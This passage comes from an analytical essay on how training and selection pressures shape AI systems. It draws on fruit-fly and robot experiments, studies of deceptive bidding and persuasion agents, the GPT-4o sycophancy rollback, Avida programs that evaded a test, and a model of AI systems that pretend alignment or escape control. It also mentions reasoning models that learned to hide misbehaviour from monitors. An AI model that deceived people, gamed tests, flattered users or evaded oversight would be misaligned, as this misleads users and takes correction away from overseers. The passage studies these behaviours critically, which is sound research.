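The two levels can also have different measures of success. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system built at the company Weco AI. Its inner level is a research agent that tries to improve pieces of code, such as a program that trains a model, and gets a public score for each attempt. Its outer level rewrites the research agent's code, runs the new version on a set of tasks, and scores the results on private data that the agent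 never sees. The system adopts the new version only if its average private score beats the best so far. Every agent gets the same budget for each task, so a new version can't win by having a larger budget.

In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by a research agent that the company's staff had developed over two years. In two more runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent also matched or beat the staff's agent on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike the tasks used to select it.

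Reward hacking also fell, although nobody had made this a goal. On a separate set of tasks, the rate dropped from 55% for the original agent to 32%, compared with 39% for the staff's agent. The private scores probably explain much of the drop, because a trick that raises only the public score produces code that does badly on private data, and agents that rely on such tricks then lose their place. A rate of 32% is still far too high for the agent to be trusted.

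In both the Capture the Flag project and AIDE², people chose the selection criterion and controlled all the copying, so both are cases of breeding, even though the Capture the Flag agents' internal rewards evolved. They show that selection can increase the benefits of training when someone has carefully matched the two, but in a market no one is responsible for doing that.

### When learning hides inherited differences

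Learning can also weaken selection. In the customer-service example, training that brought the two versions closer together cut the effect of selection from 0.04 to 0.01. Paenke and colleagues analyse a model by Daniel Papaj in which insects have to adapt to a single host plant. Each insect inherits a response between 0 and 1, where 1 is ideal, and every learning trial closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. Fitness depends on the average response over the insect's life:

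fitness = 1 − (1 − average response)²

Without learning, an insect born with a response of 0.6 has a fitness of 0.84 and leaves 2.3 times as many offspring as one born with a response of 0.2, which has a fitness of 0.36. With 100 learning trials that each close about 6% of the gap, the fitnesses rise to 0.996 and 0.982, and the advantage shrinks to just over 1%. Selection for a good inherited response almost stops. Biologists call this the hiding effect, because learning hides genetic differences from selection.

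To predict which effect will occur, Paenke and colleagues define a gain function:

g(x) = fitness with learning / fitness without learning

for an individual with inherited value x. They prove that if g rises as x approaches the favoured value, learning speeds up evolution. If g falls, learning slows evolution down, and if g is constant, it makes no difference. The proof assumes that reproduction is proportional to fitness and that the whole population is on one slope, with no valley to cross.

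The gain function g explains why raising both versions by 0.05 in the customer-service table slightly weakened selection, from 0.040 to 0.038. The weaker version's fitness rose by 6.3% and the stronger one's by only 4.2%, so g was lower for the stronger version. Selection depends on proportional differences in fitness, and equal help reduces them under this fitness rule. When training spread the versions apart, g instead rose from 0.875 for the weaker version to 1.083 for the stronger.

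An experiment with fruit flies showed both effects. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki let the flies lay eggs on pineapple or orange and bred only from the eggs on one fruit. For some populations, they first added a bitter chemical temporarily to the other fruit, which gave the flies a chance to learn to avoid it. After 23 generations, they measured the flies' inherited preference without the chemical.

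| Fruit used for breeding | Preference for it at the start | After 23 generations without learning | After 23 generations with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pineapple | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Orange | 58% | 72% | 66% |

Learning sped up the evolution of a preference for pineapple and slowed the evolution of a preference for orange. Paenke and colleagues suggest that the effect depended on the flies' initial preference. Flies that strongly prefer the wrong fruit rarely try the right one, so they learn little, while flies that already prefer the right fruit have little left to learn. Learning would then help most at some point between these extremes. A population starting below that point would evolve faster with learning, and one starting above it would evolve more slowly. They built a simulation on this assumption and got the same pattern. But the flies might also learn differently about the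 two fruits, and Mery and Kawecki discuss other explanations.

The amount of learning also matters. If Hinton and Nowlan's organisms had only ten trials each, an organism with ten question marks and no mistakes would have an average fitness of about 1.1, barely better than one with a mistake. If they had a million trials, an organism with ten question marks would do almost as well as one born with the whole network correct, so selection would do little to replace the question marks. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* found that evolution was slow with no learning or too much, and fastest with an intermediate amount.

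Learning hides inherited differences from selection less when it takes a lot of time and energy. *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* gives the example of an animal that may die if it can't learn to walk early in life. Selection then favours any inherited feature that speeds up the learning, and over many generations a behaviour that animals once had to learn can become an instinct. The paper treats the time and energy that learning takes as a key part of this process, which is known as the Baldwin effect.

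The hiding effect may even appear late in Hinton and Nowlan's own simulation. Houghton reports that question marks still make up about 45% of genes after the 0s have gone, and that this share then stays steady. Hinton and Nowlan say selection hardly favours replacing the last few question marks because a few trials are enough to set those switches. But 45% of 20 genes is nine, and an organism with nine question marks needs 512 trials on average to set them correctly.

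A lack of variation is probably part of the reason. Belew says the simulation had no mutation, and many later genes probably come from the two or so early winners. In an organism with no 0s, each gene has a two-in-three chance of starting as a ?. At any given position, two such organisms would therefore both have a ? about 44% of the time, and neither could then pass on a 1 there.

Cooperation, like learning, can speed up selection at first and then slow it down. Houghton replaced learning with cooperation in groups of four agents. A group succeeded if, for each of 20 genes, at least one member had the right version. The average agent went quickly from 6 right genes to 16, then improved much more slowly. When each member has 16 right genes, a group succeeds 97% of the time, so an agent's wrong genes rarely make its group fail.

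Inherited behaviour can also protect bad learning. Ackley and Littman ran one well-adapted population far beyond their original time limit. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe the shielding effect known from such long runs, in which a good inherited action network shields a badly adapted learning network from selection. An agent that avoids carnivores from birth may survive even if its evaluation network gives carnivores a high score. Selection doesn't remove the faulty goal because it does little harm while the inborn habit lasts.

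Both kinds of hiding could occur in language models. Suppose a company has two base models, and one often invents references. Additional training makes both equally accurate in ordinary use. Customers then have no reason to prefer either, and the company may build its next product on the flawed one because it is cheaper to run. The flaw could return if another developer retrains that model for a different job and weakens the earlier correction. To prevent this, the company would have to compare the base models before the additional training, while the difference is still visible.

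## When user and market feedback is used to adapt language models

A user's satisfaction with a chatbot's answer can affect later models in two ways. If the user presses the thumbs-up button, the rating may become part of the reward used to train the next version. A satisfied user is also more likely to keep using the product, and usage helps determine which version the company keeps.

Training and selection form a loop. Users prefer some answers to others, and developers train the model on a reward based on those preferences. They then try the new version on a sample of users, release it if it does well, and start the next round of training from there. The training is explicit optimisation, while the trial on users is selection, which counts as breeding as long as the company decides what to copy. Customers who leave for a rival's chatbot add selection that nobody designed.

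Training and selection will often favour the same traits here, but they compound only if one also enlarges the effect of the other. To show this, a researcher would have to test the two separately and together, as Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo did in their simulated world. The experiments closest to this feedback loop mostly test training alone.

### Models trained to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to compete for simulated buyers, voters and social media users. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics products, campaign statements from congressional candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

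GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 personas. The model wrote two messages about each product, candidate or article, and each persona commented on both and chose one. El and Zou then used one of two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the less popular message and trained the model to write the winner. In the other method, text feedback, they also trained it to predict the comments, by lowering

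loss = −log P(winning message) − Σ log P(comment by persona i)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to a text and the sum covers all 20 personas.

Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. In the table, the gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points. Each pair of figures gives rejection fine-tuning first and text feedback second.

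| Task and harm | Model | Gain | Harm before training | Harm after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.4% and 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 6.3 and 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.4% and 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 2.4 and 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.0% and 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 4.2 and 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% and 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 5.4 and 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.0% and 4.8% |
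| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 2.8 and 2.4 | 7.8% | 6.6% and 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric also became more common in both models' campaign statements, rising from 26.7% to about 30% for Qwen. The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* makes the trade-off look stronger than it is, partly because it pairs figures from different runs. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure is for Llama after rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure is for Llama after text feedback. The 14.0% rise is relative, and equals about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

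Three pitches in a thousand are too few to explain why the trained model won. Human readers preferred its pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Qwen gained almost nothing in sales, yet its misleading pitches rose from about 9 to as many as 15 in 1,024. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less false. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. The gains in popularity persisted, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

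Misrepresentation therefore looks more like a trait that accompanies success than a cause of it. Perhaps training favoured vivid, specific writing, and models that write more specifically also invent more. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed a death toll from "at least 78" to 80. A model fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the misrepresentation comes from fine-tuning itself.

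The audience chose between messages from the same model, and no model replaced another, so the votes did not select among models, though they resemble selection. The models changed through explicit optimisation. Optimising for votes without regard to truth is enough to explain every rise in the table.

The win rates allow a rough estimate of what a market would add. If two social media apps had equal numbers of users, one running the untrained Qwen and the other running Qwen after text feedback, 3.2% of the posts users see would contain disinformation. If users divided between the apps as the simulated audience did, 57.5% would choose the trained model and the figure would rise to 3.5%. Without training, the apps would be identical and users' choices would add nothing, so the market compounds the effect of training, though only slightly in one round. With Llama, where training reduced disinformation,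 the same market would reduce it slightly further.

Developers can also refuse to fine-tune their models for some purposes. El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini on the election task through OpenAI's service, which rejected the job because of its subject. They met no similar barrier on the sales or social media tasks.

### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, kept the model parameters fixed and let agents revise their prompts. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents bid for a contract. In one, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer can meet the budget but needs 21 days, while a senior one needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise what the client wants. GPT-4o plays both the client, who sees only what the bidders say, and an auditor, who knows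 the facts and counts the falsehoods.

After a session, the agent learned whether it had won, received the client's feedback and wrote itself a new strategy. It did this only once. These are the results when the instructions did not mention deception:

| Model | Contracts won, before and after | Turns containing a falsehood, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 40% → 60% |
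| Kimi-K2 | 2% → 32% | 44% → 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 64% → 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 54% → 70% |

The agents were already deceptive before any rewriting, with falsehoods in between 84% and 94% of their sessions, though Ying and colleagues describe the result as the spontaneous emergence of deception. The number of false claims per session then rose by 16% at most, while every model won at least four times as many contracts. Most of the improvement probably came from something other than the extra false claims, such as pitches that answered the client's requirements more directly.

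The "before" figures are also hard to interpret. They match the results for single-proposal bids, where the share of sessions with a falsehood should equal the share of turns with one, but the paper gives 88% and 52% for Qwen. The comparison may therefore mix two formats or two definitions.

In another version, the agents were advised not to lie because being caught would ruin their reputation. Gemini then won every contract in this version's ten scenarios. But Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without this advice, although the claims were concentrated in fewer turns. The client also had no way to catch them lying, so their reputation was never at risk.

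Deceptive strategies transferred well. Ying and colleagues took strategies that agents had written after one scenario and used them in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won every time with strategies written under encouragement to deceive, while Qwen won 67% of the time with its honesty-guided strategy. A plausible reason for the difference is that a promise to meet every requirement suits any client, while an honest pitch depends on what the bidder can do.

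The paper calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which in biology means one that no rare alternative can invade once it is common. Testing this claim requires a population in which strategies compete and spread, but here a single agent changed its own instructions once, after reading whether it had won. Pilgrim and colleagues distinguish this process from selection in a population. It is closer to explicit optimisation, with a language model's judgement in place of a gradient and "win the contract" as the stated objective. An objective that ignores honesty explains the result without any compounding.

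### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, involved both training and a choice between versions. The company released the update on 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April.

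OpenAI trained such updates by reinforcement learning on a mix of rewards for things like correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

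A simple model shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this. Let a be the weight on user ratings, so that

reward = (1 − a) × primary score + a × user rating

Suppose the reward gives weight a to the user rating and 1 − a to the primary score. A candid answer has a primary score of 0.7 and a user rating of 0.6, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.8. The candid answer earns more reward as long as a is below 0.6. If one change raises a from 0.4 to 0.5 and another raises it from 0.4 to 0.55, the candid answer still earns more when each change is tested alone. Together they raise a to 0.65, and training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, but this example fits its description of changes that combined to tip the model towards flattery.

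Before release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old one. It looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The results were good, as were those of most automated tests. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that might have shown why. It launched the new version because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision.

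The *New York Times*, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, put more weight on commercial measures than OpenAI's own account did. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes its finding that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, and that managers overruled them when A/B tests showed users kept coming back. According to The Decoder's summary of the same investigation, daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of success. Unlike ratings, which record users' opinions of answers, return rates measure whether people keep using a product, which it needs to survive in a market. If return rates decided the matter, OpenAI applied the market's criterion in its own release decision.

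Training on a poor mixture of rewards explains why the new version was sycophantic. The A/B test didn't make it more sycophantic, but helped it spread from a small sample to a service with 500 million weekly users. Training and selection did more together than either could have done alone, but only in the sense that a version must be made and then chosen before it is released, which is true of almost any product launch. Stronger evidence that they reinforce each other would be sycophancy growing over several rounds, with each model built from the one that users had liked best. OpenAI withdrew the update too soon for that to happen.

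It is more worrying that thumbs-up ratings had helped to train the model and were also among the measures in the A/B test. Such a test can catch many faults, but it is badly suited to catching one that raises the model's score. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model differently.

### The correction

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Only OpenAI could copy the model, so it could replace a bad version everywhere at once, which gave it more control than any dog breeder has had.

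OpenAI then changed what it would select for. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behavioural problems even if A/B tests looked good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also planned to train the model explicitly away from sycophancy.

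This is good evidence for Boudry and Friederich's view of AI systems as domesticated. Nobody at OpenAI had set out to train a model to flatter users, and the company removed the model within days of people noticing the flattery. But the flattery was obvious within a weekend. A smaller increase in agreeableness might have pleased users, passed the same tests and remained in the model.

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, examines what such tests do over many generations. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has both a score on alignment tests and a true value to the world. A belief is deceptive if it scores well but does harm. If ρ is the correlation between test score and true value, the share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

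1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

This gives 25% when ρ is 0 and about 10% when ρ is 0.8. Models that do well on the tests then leave more copies. The deceptive share rose to 35% with ρ at 0 and fell to zero with perfect tests. Even with ρ at 0.8, some deceptive beliefs could spread through a whole population.

Stronger selection for test scores made the populations settle faster but barely changed the final share of deceptive beliefs. Test quality mattered far more. When Eicher allowed beliefs to mutate, deception fell significantly only if the evaluators improved and the tests kept changing. The simulation includes selection but no training, so it can't show whether the two compound. Its results do suggest that OpenAI was right to add new tests and will have to keep adding them.

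### How users brought GPT-4o back

The April update never returned, and GPT-4o remained available without it until August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's normal choices. Paying customers objected so strongly that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, as Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports. Some customers wanted more time to move their work to the new model, while others preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

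VentureBeat describes an argument that the user campaign against retiring GPT-4o was a kind of unintentional self-preservation by the model. Training on human feedback had given GPT-4o a style that people found supportive. The more it pleased them, the more they used it, and the more likely they were to campaign for it. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon took the campaign as evidence that the model was unsafe, because it catered to people so well that they resisted its retirement.

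The campaign is a clearer case of selection by the environment than the April episode. OpenAI had already decided to replace the model, but its customers' reaction kept it in use. No reward function had been designed to produce a model that people would defend. Optimisation of a poor measure can explain how GPT-4o acquired its manner, but it does not explain why OpenAI brought back a model it had replaced.

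Its style may also have carried over to later models. OpenAI (2026) says that feedback from these users "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have improved personalities and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the answers are. This completes a loop in which training produced a style, the style won loyal users, their loyalty kept the model in service, and OpenAI trained later models partly to satisfy them. Competitors were also narrowing OpenAI's lead, and in December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, ordered an urgent effort to improve ChatGPT, including its personalisation, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality*.

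This is the best available case for compounding in a commercial model, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how warm GPT-5.2 would have been without the campaign. OpenAI might have made it warmer anyway because of ordinary ratings. Evidence that the model inherited warmth also doesn't prove that it inherited sycophancy, since a model can be friendly while telling users that they are wrong. OpenAI's staff read the complaints and chose how to respond, so this was breeding, though under strong pressure from customers.

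Individual models can disappear quickly while a style that users like continues in their successors. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and on 13 February it removed the model from ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) estimated that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people. The figure probably understates the model's appeal, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. These users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not keep the model. GPT-5.1, which their feedback had helped to shape, left ChatGPT on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

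Some supporters of the retired GPT-4o are still trying to save it. 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that one of them proposed in October 2026 that OpenAI publish the model's parameters without its training data or methods. Developers could still use two versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, but OpenAI plans to shut those down on 14 January 2027. If OpenAI published the parameters, it could no longer withdraw a bad version from everyone in a day, as it did in April 2025.

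## Which pressure prevails when the two conflict?

OpenAI's customers got GPT-4o restored in August 2025 but could not save it in February 2026, perhaps because few people still used it by then. Nobody can rerun the episode with stronger or weaker protests to find when the outcome changes. Researchers can run a similar experiment with simulated robots by making a task more and more harmful to the robots that perform it.

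### Robots that spread their own programs

The simplest of these experiments use mEDEA, short for "minimal Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Algorithm". Each robot carries a genome, a list of numbers that sets the parameters of the small neural network driving its wheels. As the robots move around an arena, they broadcast their genomes over a short distance and store any they receive. At the end of its lifetime, a robot picks one stored genome at random, changes it slightly and starts a new lifetime with it. A robot that has received no genomes stands idle until another robot passes.

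The robots' behaviour improves even though nobody scores it. According to *Comparison of Selection Methods in On-line Distributed Evolutionary Robotics* (2015), a genome spreads if it causes many meetings with other robots and exposes its own robot to little risk. For example, a genome that sends its robot across the arena reaches many more robots than one that keeps its robot spinning on the spot.

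In *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben (2014) added a scored task and named the result MONEE. In MONEE, a robot that reaches the end of its lifetime stops and becomes an "egg", which collects genomes from passing robots for 200 time steps. Each genome arrives with the number of pucks (small objects scattered around the arena) that its robot has picked up, and the egg favours genomes with high counts. To spread, a genome must reach eggs and then be selected there over other genomes.

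The puck count is a stated objective, so these experiments set a stated measure against an unstated pressure. But MONEE uses the count to choose between whole genomes, not to calculate how to improve one. Gradient training gets far more information out of its measure, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about it.

In the first tests, the two pressures favored the same behavior, because a robot that travels widely meets more eggs and also runs over more pucks. Populations of 100 robots collected far more pucks under MONEE than under mEDEA. Their genomes reached about 40 eggs per 1,000 time steps under both, so learning the task did not make the robots worse at spreading them.

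### A task that shortens life

Haasdijk (2015), in *Combining Conflicting Environmental and Task Requirements in Evolutionary Robotics*, then made the pucks poisonous, so that picking one up cut a robot's remaining lifetime by a fixed percentage. A robot with 1,000 steps left that immediately collected two pucks would have 810 steps left at a 10% penalty and 250 at 50%. Haasdijk tested penalties of 0, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50%, with 32 runs of each. In control runs, the eggs selected genomes at random, regardless of puck count.

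In the control runs, the robots learned to avoid pucks as the penalty rose, so the environment was working against the task. When the eggs counted pucks, the robots kept collecting them. At penalties of up to 20%, they collected pucks at almost the same rate per step of active life as with no penalty. The rate fell noticeably at 50%, but these populations still collected many more pucks than the control populations did with no penalty.

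Haasdijk found this surprising, because a robot with a short life reaches fewer eggs, and a high puck count helps a genome only if it reaches one. The eggs' selection rule probably explains much of the result. An egg drew two genomes and kept the one with more pucks. If an egg holds ten genomes with different puck counts and draws two different ones, the best collector has a 20% chance of being drawn and always wins, while the worst never wins. With a random choice, each would have a 10% chance. A genome that avoids pucks gets into more eggs but loses nearly every comparison there.

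Haasdijk also measured the two pressures by the rank correlation between a behaviour and the number of offspring, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if their rankings match perfectly. In the control runs, the correlation between distance travelled and offspring was about 0.1. The correlation between pucks and offspring was clearly higher for penalties of up to 20%, but only slightly higher at 50%. This comparison is less convincing than the puck counts, because it takes the environment's pressure from separate runs and measures it by distance travelled, not by how well robots avoided poison.

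### Changing the balance

Haasdijk concludes that the outcome depends on the relative strength of the two pressures, and that even a small difference may decide it. The 2014 experiments had already included a case in which environmental selection prevailed. The pucks came in red and green, and the researchers wanted each population to collect both, but they made the environment favour specialists. A robot that collected only one colour moved at full speed, while one that collected equal numbers of each moved at half speed. When eggs scored robots by their total number of pucks, the score did not reward balance and so did not counteract specialisation, and most populations came to collect almost nothing but one colour.

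To restore the balance, Haasdijk and colleagues used an exchange rate that gave more weight to whichever colour was scarcer among the genomes each egg had received. If those genomes brought 30 green pucks and 10 red ones, a red puck would count about three times as much as a green one. Populations then collected the two colours in roughly equal numbers, despite the loss of speed. But when the researchers made the pressure to specialise strong enough, the populations specialised anyway.

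Settings unrelated to the task can also change the balance. Shorter lifetimes greatly strengthened selection for collecting pucks. Limiting broadcast range to about a third of a robot's length weakened selection for both collecting pucks and travelling.

The supply of energy also matters. In *Understanding Environmental Influence in an Open-Ended Evolutionary Algorithm*, Steyven, Hart and Paechter varied how many energy tokens an arena held and how much each was worth. With too little energy, the whole population died out within a few generations, which no task score could have prevented. How the energy was divided also mattered. In a population of 100 robots, the median age was 667 steps with 200 tokens worth 1,150 units each, and 1,059 steps when the same total was split into 1,150 tokens worth 200 units each. They ran each setting only five times, so small differences between settings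 may be due to chance.

A score can also support survival. Steyven (2017), in *A Closer Look at Adaptation Mechanisms in Simulated Environment-Driven Evolutionary Swarm Robotics*, a doctoral thesis at Edinburgh Napier University, scored mEDEA robots on how well they kept themselves supplied with energy:

score = (own energy gain − neighbours' average gain) / standard deviation of neighbours' gains

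If a robot gained 300 units while its neighbours gained 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, it would score 2. When robots used these scores to choose among the genomes they had received, populations had more energy after 500 generations, and more robots were still active, than when robots chose at random. Random choice had let poor genomes spread by luck. For example, a robot good at finding energy might adopt the genome of one that circled in a corner.

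The score rewarded what survival already required, so this result can't show which pressure would prevail in a conflict. It does show that the score's effect depends heavily on the rule for choosing a genome. Always taking the genome with the highest score worked, and so did a lottery weighted by score. Drawing two genomes and keeping the higher-scoring one made no significant difference in Steyven's experiments. But the same kind of rule in Haasdijk's eggs was strong enough to keep robots collecting pucks that halved their remaining lives.

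### Programs that behaved differently in the test

In MONEE, the puck count came from what a robot had done in the arena, so a genome could not earn a high count without collecting pucks. Other tests are run outside the environment where the systems normally operate. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how Charles Ofria, one of the developers of Avida, tried to stop its programs from evolving to copy themselves faster so that he could study other effects of mutation separately.

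Whenever a program mutated, Ofria's system measured the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment and deleted any mutant that copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main population.

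Ofria next used the same random mixture of inputs in the test as in the main environment. Copying speeds still rose, because some programs now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped them up. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could then outpace its rivals. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the main population and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

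In Avida, the screening removed programs that copied quickly in the test, while the main environment favoured programs that copied quickly there. Programs that copied quickly only outside the test became common, although none of them could have understood that it was being tested. Hendrycks predicted the same result for AI systems when he compared safety tests with Volkswagen's emissions tests. The experimenter's rule prevailed only once it applied to how programs behaved in the main environment.

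### How large a penalty on copying must be

People who want to suppress a trait in AI systems can also restrict copying, by refusing to deploy systems that have the trait or denying them computing power. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, calculate how severe such restrictions must be. In their model, aligned systems spend a fraction c of their resources on serving people, while self-directed systems spend everything on copying themselves. An aligned system therefore makes 1 − c copies for every copy a self-directed system makes.

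Suppose people can reduce the copying of self-directed systems by a fraction π. Aligned systems then become more common if

1 − c > 1 − π

so the penalty π must be larger than the cost c. If alignment costs 10%, the penalty must exceed 10%.

Inspectors may miss some self-directed systems. If they catch 60% and never penalise an aligned system by mistake, self-directed systems leave an average of 1 − 0.6π copies, where π is the penalty. The penalty must exceed the copying disadvantage of aligned systems divided by the share of self-directed systems caught, which here is 0.10 / 0.6, or about 17%. If inspectors caught fewer than 10%, even a complete ban on copying those they caught would not be enough.

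This calculation assumes that every self-directed system has the same chance of being caught in each generation. If the 40% that escape do so because of a feature that their copies inherit, they and their copies are never penalized. They leave 1 copy for every 0.9 that aligned systems leave, so their ratio to aligned systems would almost triple in ten generations. A larger penalty on the other 60% would not change this. Ofria's first test failed for the same reason.

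Lo and Zhao include this possibility by adding two more types. One pretends to be aligned when people evaluate it, and the other replicates through channels that people don't control. Both avoid the penalty, but pretending and escaping also reduce the number of copies a system makes. Inspectors make mistakes in both directions, so they sometimes penalise aligned systems. In the example below, alignment reduces copies per generation by 10%, pretending by 15% and escaping by 20%, relative to a self-directed system with no penalty. Inspectors judge 10% of systems wrongly.

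| Penalty | Self-directed | Aligned | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

The 10% penalty is too weak, and self-directed systems win. At 30%, aligned systems win. At 90%, the pretenders win, because aligned systems pay a heavy penalty whenever inspectors misjudge them. If ε is the error rate and d is the cost of pretending or escaping, whichever is cheaper, aligned systems win only when

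c / (1 − 2ε + cε) < π < (d − c) / (ε(1 − c))

which here means a penalty between about 12% and 56%. The upper limit depends heavily on the cost of evasion. If pretending cost less than 10%, no penalty would favour alignment. If pretending and escaping each cost more than 19%, even a complete ban would favour it. Making evasion more expensive can therefore achieve what a harsher penalty can't.

Some evidence suggests that penalties on AI systems can have this effect. Lo and Zhao cite work by Baker and colleagues, who penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong optimisation pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. This was training rather than selection among systems, but in both cases the penalty depended on what evaluators could see.

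### Rewards, rescue and the end of control

People can also reward alignment. Suppose they give a bonus to 90% of aligned systems and, by mistake, to 10% of self-directed ones. On average, an aligned system receives 0.8 more bonuses than a self-directed one. If alignment reduces a system's copying by 10%, a bonus worth 12.5% of its normal copying would offset the loss.

Lo and Zhao's main result concerns rarer help. All the copies of a model may share the same parameters and data centres, so a single fault can disable them together. Suppose this happens in a fraction p of generations, people restore only the copies that have behaved in an aligned way, and the systems can't restore themselves. If copies of a model choose the aligned action with probability f, the model's average growth, on a logarithmic scale, is

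p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − cf) + a constant

A model that never behaves in an aligned way dies out at the first failure, but one that always does grows more slowly in every normal generation. Selection therefore favours aligned behaviour a fraction f = p / c of the time, up to a maximum of 1, where p is the share of generations in which failures strike and c is the share of growth that a fully aligned model loses in a normal generation. If p is 2% and c is 10%, selection favours aligned behaviour 20% of the time. AI systems that depend on people for rescue therefore have some reason to serve them, but not much if they rarely need rescuing. The favoured share falls further, possibly to zero, if people often rescue the wrong systems or if AI systems learn to repair themselves.

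A penalty works only while people can enforce it. If they lose control of copying and don't favour aligned systems in any other way, a 5% copying disadvantage per generation for fully aligned systems would cut their ratio to self-directed ones to about 8% of its earlier level in 50 generations (0.95⁵⁰). The decline can also be slow enough to mislead people. In some of Lo and Zhao's simulations, aligned behaviour averaged at least 87% of all behaviour over the first 50 generations after control ended, although selection would eventually reduce it to between 20% and 48%.

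People could also lose the ability to impose penalties. In another part of the model, the maximum penalty depends on how many people can still manage without AI. Keeping that ability takes resources and helps only when AI systems fail, so reliable systems leave fewer people able to control them. In Lo and Zhao's model, this happens through differences in human birth rates, which would be much too slow to matter for current AI. A company that dismisses its human inspectors because the systems rarely fail would lose the same ability within a few budget cycles.

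Nobody knows how much alignment, pretending or escape actually disadvantages a system, and Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Their model also assumes that systems don't plan ahead. A system that could predict its evaluators' decisions might find ways to pretend that disadvantage it less, which would lower the highest penalty that still favours alignment.

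### When AI systems design their successors

In Lo and Zhao's model of penalties, people affect how quickly each type in a fixed set grows. In Harris's model, AI systems keep designing new types, and people control only each design's fitness, by allocating computing power.

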